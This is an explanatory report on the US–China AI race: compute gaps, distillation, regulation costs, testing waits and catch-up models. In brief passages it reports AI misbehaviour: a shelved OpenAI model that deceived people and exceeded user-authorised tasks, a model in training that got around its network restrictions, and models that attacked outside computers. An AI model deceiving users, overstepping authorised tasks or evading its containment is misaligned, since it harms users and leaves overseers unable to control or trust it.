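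Kimi K3 also benefited from the timing of its release, when GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old, Fable 5 was five weeks old, and their successors were not yet out. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that by September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, however. The article also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between two other recent models, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to American models' outputs.

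### What public scores miss

Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.2, thinks the gap may be widening for this reason. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 adds that American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which might hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so the published gap understates the real one only by the difference between the two countries' release delays.

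Scores may also exaggerate how useful a model is. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail. American companies do this too, but a follower with less compute gains more from focusing on benchmarks, and Interconnects considers GLM-5.3 probably narrower than its American rivals. Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at maximum effort, which typically took far more computation than its competitors used. By contrast, AISI thinks it slightly underrated open models because it did little to adapt its tests to them.

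A month of lead also means more than it used to, so a lead that stays at six months may represent a growing difference in what the two sides' models can do. The length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks almost three times as long. Zvi writes that the gap is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

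### How much more compute?

Estimates of total AI compute in the United States range from about five times China's to about 16 times, the figure 80,000 Hours gives. 80,000 Hours also says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Lin Junyang, who was the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese labs.

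These numbers measure different things. Lin compared companies, and a single Chinese company is at a greater disadvantage than the country as a whole, because China's chips are spread among dozens of developers. The figure of 50 is for production, but China uses far more computing power than it produces. According to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's computing power will come from American chips that it bought, smuggled or rented by the end of 2027.

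Estimates of national totals also depend on whether they count the chips located in a country or the chips its companies use, including those rented abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and other Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and Singapore. Researchers also have to guess how many chips are smuggled and decide how to count the million or more graphics cards for gaming and design that Chinese firms bought this year for AI. Counting chips without accounting for their speed would make China look stronger, because Huawei's leading chip performs about a third as many calculations per second as Nvidia's, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

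A compute ratio does not convert directly into a lead in months. Lin said that serving customers took up the vast majority of his company's compute, so the disadvantage in research could be greater than total compute suggests. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, but the gap in test scores is half that. Learning from American models accounts for much of the difference.

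The lead in making chips looks more durable than the lead in models. Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half of the chips from China's main manufacturer worked, against 90% at Taiwan's TSMC, and that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined, from 2017 to 2024, were trained on Western hardware. They expected China to stay at least a generation behind for years unless export controls weakened or China solved several hard problems in record time. Their evidence dates from July 2025, but six months later Chinese researchers speaking at a conference in Beijing put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic, and pointed to China's rise in electric cars.

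### Advantages that may not be advantages

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans stay anxious because they look past test scores to other supposed Chinese strengths, and mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable pacing. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

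Talent is one measure of the lead. Prominent researchers have returned from America to run Chinese laboratories, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and can offer less compute for experiments. The retention figure is good evidence about people who had already moved, but weak evidence about graduates who never leave China. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and that a growing number stay there.

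China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that Americans have more per person. But the amount per person matters little to a data centre, which needs spare power in one place. Her stronger reply is that China is short of advanced chips and memory, and extra electricity can make up for the shortage only by letting companies run less efficient chips.

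Developers in both countries do their initial training on much the same mostly Western internet, where Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the content, so China's surveillance state does not give it the advantage in data at this stage that people imagine. Initial training also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, as the companies do more later training with specialised data. China's industry for producing that data is young, and its laboratories still buy some from others.

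### Does wide use matter more than the best model?

Qian's list of doubtful advantages also includes commercial success, open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Many people take these more seriously than talent or electricity, and believe the country that uses AI most will gain more than the country with the best model. Scott Alexander thinks China's plan is to gain in this way. The Decoder suggests that once models are good enough, a low price may attract businesses more than the best performance, and cites Cursor, an American coding company that built its own model on a Chinese open one. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, said Kimi K3 could force investors to rethink the industry if firms increasingly chose free Chinese models over expensive American ones. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's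 AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that America has three leading developers, while China has a changing group of dozens.

So far, usage figures put China behind the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. Chinese companies earn less partly because they give models away, but free models do not always spread widely. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month. The best evidence for a Chinese advantage would be figures on use in factories, hospitals and public services, which revenue and chatbot user counts hardly reflect.

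Even if China does lead in everyday use, people draw opposite conclusions about regulation from that lead. Some say the best models are America's only advantage, so it must not slow them down. But if use matters more than having the best model, a few months' delay at the frontier harms America less, and the rules to worry about are those on everyday use, like Colorado's.

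## How much do rules slow AI developers down?

Estimates of the delay run from a few days to several months, depending mainly on the kind of rule. Publishing a safety plan takes up lawyers' and testers' time but doesn't delay any model, while a mandatory wait before a company can use its newest model for research directly slows progress. Almost all the estimates are rough, and several come from people or trade groups with a stake in the answer. Economists have measured the effects of older rules more carefully, but few of the firms they studied were as rich as frontier AI companies.

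### Transparency laws

The best-known estimate of what transparency laws cost AI developers is from Scott Alexander's November 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test published models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. Because companies pay better than charities, he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1% to the cost of training.

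He then asked some people who work at AI companies, who said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips that he expected safety campaigners to ask for next. If American developers could afford to train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% rise in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

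Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, a fall from a tenfold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens the lead by a little under 1%, or three to six days.

Alexander grants that he may be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might pile up. By the same conversion, one rule that raised training costs by 10% would set the leader back two to four weeks. Ten of them would double the cost of training, cut the advantage from tenfold to fivefold, and set the leader back three and a half to seven months. So his conclusion holds if he is wrong by that much about one rule, but not if he is wrong by that much about ten.

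The weakest step in Alexander's argument is converting everything into money. A company that spends billions can hire more testers, but it can't recover a week in which a finished model sits waiting, and it can't easily replace its best researchers. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. No law required these moves, but they suggest that safety work mostly takes the time of scarce staff. Alexander's allowance for that rests on remarks by a few unnamed employees.

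Other evidence supports Alexander on cost. In its report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls on Congress to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year. If a single company paid all of that, it would add about a third of a percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run. But Alexander's $25 million of tests would raise costs by a quarter for a developer that spent only $100 million on training. The California and New York laws deal with this by applying their main duties to the biggest companies.

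A legal duty also adds less work than it requires, because the large companies already do much of that work. Zvi thinks it would be "insane" for a major developer not to test a model before release, or not to have outsiders test it. If he is right, requiring these tests by law adds little delay, but it also adds little safety unless the law changes what happens when a model fails.

Opponents can argue that light rules lead to heavy ones, which is a stronger reply than disputing the cost of a safety plan. When the White House rewrote its 2026 testing order to rule out mandatory licences, Sacks told a senior official that he still feared the voluntary reviews would one day become compulsory, according to Tech Policy Press. Alexander had foreseen this worry and tried to estimate the cost of the next round of demands, but he was partly wrong. Within about a year, Amodei was asking for compulsory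 tests, a government power to block models and a limit on the speed of AI research, none of which fits inside an extra 1%. The transparency laws did not necessarily lead to these heavier proposals, which came from the head of an AI company after models attacked outside computers. But Alexander's figure now covers only the lightest rules under discussion.

Nobody commissioned his estimate, but he counts himself among the people who want such rules.

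### Testing before release

A required test slows a company down only by the days it adds to those the company would have spent anyway. Anthropic had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before announcing the model. A 30-day government review could have fit within those six weeks, while a 90-day review would have added almost seven more.

The cut from 90 days to 30 in Trump's voluntary order mattered to companies. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks calls it "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release. He also understood that the order would cover only models with a big jump in hacking ability, not each new version of an existing model. By his account, then, the signed order would barely slow developers down.

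Companies have already chosen delays longer than the ones they lobbied against. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, reports that the company held Mythos back from February to June. That four-month delay was longer than the 90 days that Trump declined to ask for, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

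OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests found that the model deceived people more than its predecessor had and sometimes went beyond the task that users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. OpenAI also halted the training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now demands stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout training, and admits that this slows its releases.

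These episodes show that a leading company can absorb delays of weeks or months. They are weaker evidence about delays that a government imposes, because a company can choose to wait when it does the least harm and stop when it likes. Even so, OpenAI has cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for standards that bind everyone (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

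#### The queue

Approval may take longer than the law allows. Sacks argued this in August 2026, comparing a proposed testing body to the office where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as expecting models to be "lined up in a queue" and saying that the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines take "years".

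For medicines, companies spend most of those years on trials in patients before they apply. After an initial check of the paperwork, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a new drug in about ten months, or six for urgent ones. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the check takes 60 days and that an approval in 61 days tied the record for the fastest approval of a biological medicine. AI tests need no patients and can finish in days or weeks, so "years" is a poor forecast for AI approvals. Still, an agency modelled on the FDA would need about 60 days just to check that an application was complete, twice as long as Trump's whole 30-day review.

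Sacks's argument is stronger for other approvals. In 2024 the median environmental impact statement, which large American building projects need before they can go ahead, took 2.2 years. In mid-2025 employers waited a median of 1,256 days for an employer-sponsored green card under the regular procedure. The Cato Institute's *Legal Immigration Needs a BAAJA* (2026) gives both figures and attributes the delays to a lack of enforceable deadlines. The institute is libertarian and campaigns against such procedures, but these are measured waits. The 2024 median for impact statements exceeded the two-year limit Congress set in 2023, although many of those statements began before the law passed.

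Whether AI models would queue like this depends on how many need approval. Suppose an agency can test ten models a year. If companies submit eight, waits stay short, but if they submit twelve, the backlog grows by two each year, and after three years a new applicant waits more than seven months for testing to begin. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A rule that covered every version from every company could easily overwhelm a small agency, while one that covered only large jumps in ability would give it a handful of cases a year.

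Congress could also write a deadline into the law, after which a company may release its model if the agency has not objected. That would cap the delay, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. The agency would therefore need enough funding to finish its reviews on time.

The most abrupt interruption of 2026 came on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears that someone could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could download and keep it. The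 department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by the start of July, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreign customers' trust will be slow to return. A sudden order with no testing schedule is harder for a company to plan for than a test of known length, and an agency with power to block models could issue more such orders. Amodei, who wants the government to have that power, also wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

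### Limits on the speed of research

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict developers more than the similar-sounding wait that Trump struck out of his order. Trump's draft dealt with release, so a company could still have used a model to build the next one while waiting to release it. Amodei's plan would prohibit that, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, so the delay depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days of work with the old model achieves what 40 days with the new one would have, so a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the same wait delays research by 40 days. In general, a wait of W days delays research by W × (1 − 1/r) days, where r is the speed-up from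 the new model.

The company loses that time again with every generation, so short waits can add up to a long delay. The loss from each wait also grows as AI does more of the research, because r rises. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted is still hopelessly small, even if AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the abilities he fears. Six of these waits total 84 days, and the company would lose that much time only if research stopped completely during each one.

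Two groups of researchers have put Amodei's numbers into a computer model of AI development built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calculated the delay to two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

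| Measure | Delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | about 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all office work | Lifland |
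| Wait of 14 days | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous abilities | Lifland |

The two sets of figures agree, but that is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. Both also depend on the assumption that AI will soon speed up AI research a great deal. If that does not happen, a new AI model would be little better than the old one for research, and a wait would barely slow progress. The evidence for a speedup is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models were on a faster trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Lifland also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. A law that covered only much stronger models would delay progress less.

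The delay in the last row of the table is surprisingly short. Amodei called Anthropic's postponement of its next training run substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Yet Lifland's calculation puts the resulting delay in dangerous abilities at just two or three days, because Anthropic continued its research and can use what it learns in the later run. Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

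The postponement is also hard for outsiders to check. The blog Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its preparations are good enough. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed with regulators before selling its shares, where it warned that safety measures could slow it down "relative to competitors". A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

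How much a required wait slows a company can depend as much on its details as on its length. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a wait of 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before a company may use a model internally for anything but safety tests. The wait would start when the company files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. If the company can file an early version and then use a later, similar one, the wait overlaps with training and causes less delay. If only the final version counts, every late fix restarts the wait. The proposal would let companies keep training the model during the wait, partly because a ban on training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

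Some proposals set no fixed length for the delay. OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before anyone builds a much more capable one. The delay would depend on how quickly researchers learn to do this, and could be anywhere from nothing to years. The AI Futures Project expects years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, far longer than any American lead, so he wants an agreement with China.

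IFP describes a version that would slow companies less. It would identify the dangerous kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would move researchers and compute to safety work or new products instead of standing idle. IFP thinks progress under such a rule could still be much faster than it is today, though the company would make less progress than it would without the rule.

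### Rules on use

The burden of rules on everyday use of AI is the hardest to estimate, because it falls on thousands of organisations that may decide not to bother with AI. Alexander regards Colorado's AI Act as worse for America than any of the safety bills, but he doesn't estimate the harm. The Act's duties take up a school's or small lender's time, and the organisation may be unable to tell whether it has complied. The Act as passed in 2024 exempted many organisations with fewer than 50 employees from the yearly assessments, which lowers the total burden but gives a growing firm a reason to stay small.

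There are more estimates for European law, and they depend a good deal on who made them. The European Commission, which wanted the draft AI Act to pass, paid for a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. The study put the extra cost of complying at up to about 17% of the investment in a high-risk system. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation used figures from that work to claim that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. Researchers at the Brussels centre objected that the 17% applied only to companies that did none of the required things already, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15% of the total.

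ITIF made a similar argument more recently in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (Wooster 2026), which reports that Meta spent 590,000 hours of engineering time complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to a year's work for 355 full-time engineers. The figure comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Meta. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for very large online platforms and does not regulate AI training. Even if each engineer cost half a million dollars a year, the total would be about $180 million, or roughly 0.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Losing good engineers hurts a company more than losing money, but 355 people is a small part of a workforce of around 70,000.

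Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour more regulation at home, concede that Europe, which has almost no frontier AI companies, shows the danger of too much, but they add that its start-ups also have less access to venture capital. The AI Act is a less likely cause because its duties on makers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, long after Europe had fallen behind. Older European rules on data and employment may have contributed.

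### What economists have found about older rules

France is an unusually good place to test how regulation affects innovation, because many labour rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a staff committee, share profits with workers and follow stricter redundancy procedures, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen combined records on French firms with their patents. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but that likelihood drops sharply just below 50 employees. They also found that when demand for firms' products rose for reasons outside their control, most firms patented more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because growth would have pushed them over it.

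In an economic model fitted to these patterns, the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and lowered innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Nearly all the loss was in minor improvements. Firms made about as many radical inventions as they would have without the rules.

The leading AI companies are far above any threshold of this kind and would not shrink to escape one, so the effect on them should be small. It could be larger for the companies just behind them. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute or revenue gives mid-sized developers a reason to stay below it. If they did, the leaders would face fewer domestic challengers. The finding about radical inventions is also only partly reassuring, because a lead of a few months over China may consist largely of many small improvements.

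*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found much larger effects among 4.1 million phone apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The researchers estimated that people's use of apps, and the benefit they get from them, would be about a third lower in the long run. The loss is so large in their model because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so fewer new apps mean fewer popular ones.

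Most of the apps' developers were tiny, and many earned almost nothing from an app, so even a modest legal cost made them give up. A company that spends billions on one model will not abandon it over a compliance bill. The study is therefore much better evidence about rules on use, and about start-ups that build products on other companies' models, than about frontier developers. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not measure the benefits of better privacy.

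The closest parallel to the fear of losing a lead is American research on human embryonic stem cells. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists in other countries could carry on, some of them under looser rules. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations between scientific papers to compare how American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries before and after the decision. American output fell 35 to 40% short of the expected level. The shortfall was concentrated between 2001 and 2003 and then shrank. Scientists at elite American universities, and those who worked with foreign partners, led the recovery.

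So a national limit can move part of a field abroad, at least for a while. Someone who fears regulation could point out that two years is longer than the whole American lead in AI. Someone who does not could reply that the best-funded researchers found a way around the limit, and that AI companies are better funded than any university. Neither argument fully applies to AI, however. Bush restricted only federal money, so private and state money could fill the gap. AI companies already pay for their own research, so a law limiting what they may do with their models would be harder to avoid. It would act more like a ban than a funding cut, and the stem-cell figures may understate its effect. A transparency law, by contrast, would not restrict research.

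Rules can also make companies more inventive. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find improvements they had overlooked. With Claas van der Linde, he described how the defence company Raytheon had to stop using ozone-destroying chemicals to clean circuit boards, and found a substitute that cleaned better and cost less. Economists call this idea the Porter hypothesis. Its weak form is that rules lead to more innovation of some kind, and its strong form is that the gains outweigh the cost of complying.

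The weak form has held up fairly well. Jaffe and Palmer's *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that a 10% rise in spending on pollution control went with about 1.5% more spending on research. It found little sign that the industries obtained more patents as a result. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review by Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and Lanoie, concluded that the evidence was fairly clear for the weak form and mixed for the strong form.

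For AI, the weak form would mean that testing rules lead companies to invent better ways of monitoring and controlling models, which seems likely. The strong form would mean that the rules make a company faster or more profitable overall. Customers may pay more for a model that stays within its instructions, and a company that finds faults early avoids emergency stops like OpenAI's 11-day one in September. But Porter's argument depends on firms having missed something worth doing, and one would expect rich companies in fierce competition to have missed less than most. Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt that, since it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei thinks the number is typical of the industry. Those repairs make models harder to steal but probably do little to make them more capable.

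## If the leader slows down, how soon can a follower catch up?

The simplest answer is that the leader can delay by no more than its lead. Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. On this view, if American companies lead by six months, they can delay by six months, and any longer delay puts China ahead.

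That sum is right only if the follower keeps up its speed after the leader slows. Chinese developers owe some of their speed to diffusion from American work, through distillation, published ideas, stolen secrets and cheaper second-hand data. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could still learn from existing ones, but they would have less to learn as they got closer, and would have to close the rest of the gap through their own research. So catch-up time should be longer than the lead, and how much longer depends on how much of the follower's speed comes from the leader.

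AI Futures Project puts the United States' lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. By acting alone, the United States could hardly gain even one year if catching up takes no longer than the lead, and could gain about one year, but not two, if it takes a year.

### How much of China's speed comes from America?

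A company with less compute than its rivals can keep up by finding better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, or training on their models' outputs (distillation), according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Only the first can put it ahead, because the other two require a leader to copy from. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass the leader.

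Copying methods can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that learns a new method on the day of a release still has to train a model with it. That might take three months, and the leader keeps improving its own models in the meantime.

Distillation helps more, because it lets a follower skip the most expensive part of the work. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A follower can train on the leader's successful answers without running the failed attempts itself. In one experiment,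 training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

ChinaTalk regards an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) as the best work on how much these factors matter. IFP starts with a sixteenfold American advantage in compute, which accounts for the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, from the few available experiments, such as DeepSeek's with its R1 model, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the measured lead.

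The estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings of compute, so by IFP's figures each doubling is worth a little over three months. If the true advantage is only fivefold, in line with the lowest estimates, compute alone would give a lead of about 7.5 months, and distillation would be worth only one month. The conversion from compute to months is uncertain too. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of 14 to 29 months, and China's gain from American work would be between eight and 22 months.

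The evidence on distillation is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it saved several-fold in compute on graduate-level science questions and at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29% on a hard mathematics contest where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation stretches a follower's compute several-fold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. IFP's 6.5 months is equivalent to a fourfold saving, which fits that guess.

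Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects the total gain from American work is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation. A company that waits a few months may also be able to buy the same training data the leader bought, for a fraction of the price.

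ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt that China's developers are keeping up because they use their compute better. Richer companies can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers, and they can adopt Chinese improvements in efficiency as easily as Chinese companies adopt theirs.

Some more direct evidence came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, and that an unnamed source attributed the delay partly to these safeguards. One late model is weak evidence, and new American limits on renting chips abroad, which took effect the same month, may also have contributed. Moonshot denies that distillation explains any of Kimi K3's gains. Release dates in 2027 should provide better evidence.

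### Limits on development, and longer holds before release

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably keep its lead under either of two policies, and gives this as a reason to think the country could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

One policy limits development itself by capping research compute or AI-run research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead substantially but not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back fewer steps than one might expect. At IFP's rate, halving American research compute would set the country back a little over three months, and cutting it to a quarter would set it back 6.5 months.

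AI Futures Project has proposed a much stricter rule. Companies would have to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for improving their models. If they would otherwise have used half to improve models, that is a tenfold cut, which at IFP's rate would delay them by almost 11 months, more than the measured lead. But a tenth of a sixteenfold advantage still leaves 1.6 times as much compute as China's, and Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. So if the sixteenfold figure is right, even this cut might not put China ahead.

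The other policy lets companies develop at full speed but makes them hold each new model longer for testing before release. This may leave the true gap unchanged, because that gap depends on the best models that exist, whether or not they are on sale. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American releases and that unreleased American models add another two, for a true gap of about nine months.

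Suppose American companies hold every model for an extra six months. If Chinese developers need no American help, they keep their pace. The gap between models on sale then falls from seven months to one, while the true gap stays at nine because the hold has not slowed anyone's development. If Chinese developers depend entirely on American releases, their models are delayed by six months too. The gap between models on sale then stays at seven months, and the true gap widens to 15. The actual result would probably lie in between.

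The hold has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. American companies would lose revenue, some of which would have paid for more compute, although ChinaTalk doubts that this revenue would necessarily go to Chinese companies. American hospitals, firms and soldiers can use only the models they are allowed to have, so the gap between released models matters more to them. A hold also doesn't prevent thieves from stealing an unreleased model from inside a company. And if the public gap fell to a month or two, newspapers would report that China had caught up, as some did when Kimi K3 came out, and politicians would face pressure to end the hold.

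### Catch-up time as a formula

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the reasoning about diffusion into mathematics. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, splits the follower's monthly progress into two parts:

1. Its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*.
2. Diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, *d*, of the capability gap, *G*. It adds *dG*, which is large when the gap is wide and nothing when the gap is closed.

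If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the gap shrinks at a speed of *a* + *dG* at first, then more slowly as the follower approaches. The follower draws level after ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d* months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Before the leader stopped, the follower was keeping pace at *a* + *dG* a month, so the leader's lead was *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months. Gan divides the catch-up time by this lead. This ratio depends only on how large diffusion is compared with the follower's own research, so the lead and the catch-up time together determine the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, that share is about 80% for a six-month lead, 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

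Capability can be measured in months of the leader's normal progress. In the 80% case with a six-month lead, each month the follower's own research adds about 0.2 months of progress and diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap. If the leader stops, the follower at first advances at the leader's old speed, but it slows as the gap shrinks. After six months, when the simple calculation predicts that it will have caught up, the follower is still almost two months behind, advancing at less than half that speed, and needs another six months to close the gap.

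Gan also ran a fuller simulation in which AI speeds up AI research and both countries' compute keeps growing. It gives these catch-up times for a follower that starts six months behind:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader stops |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, and the follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

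The simple view is that a country can delay by the length of its lead and no more. This is correct if the follower learns nothing from the leader, but it overstates how long the leader can delay if that follower also has equal compute.

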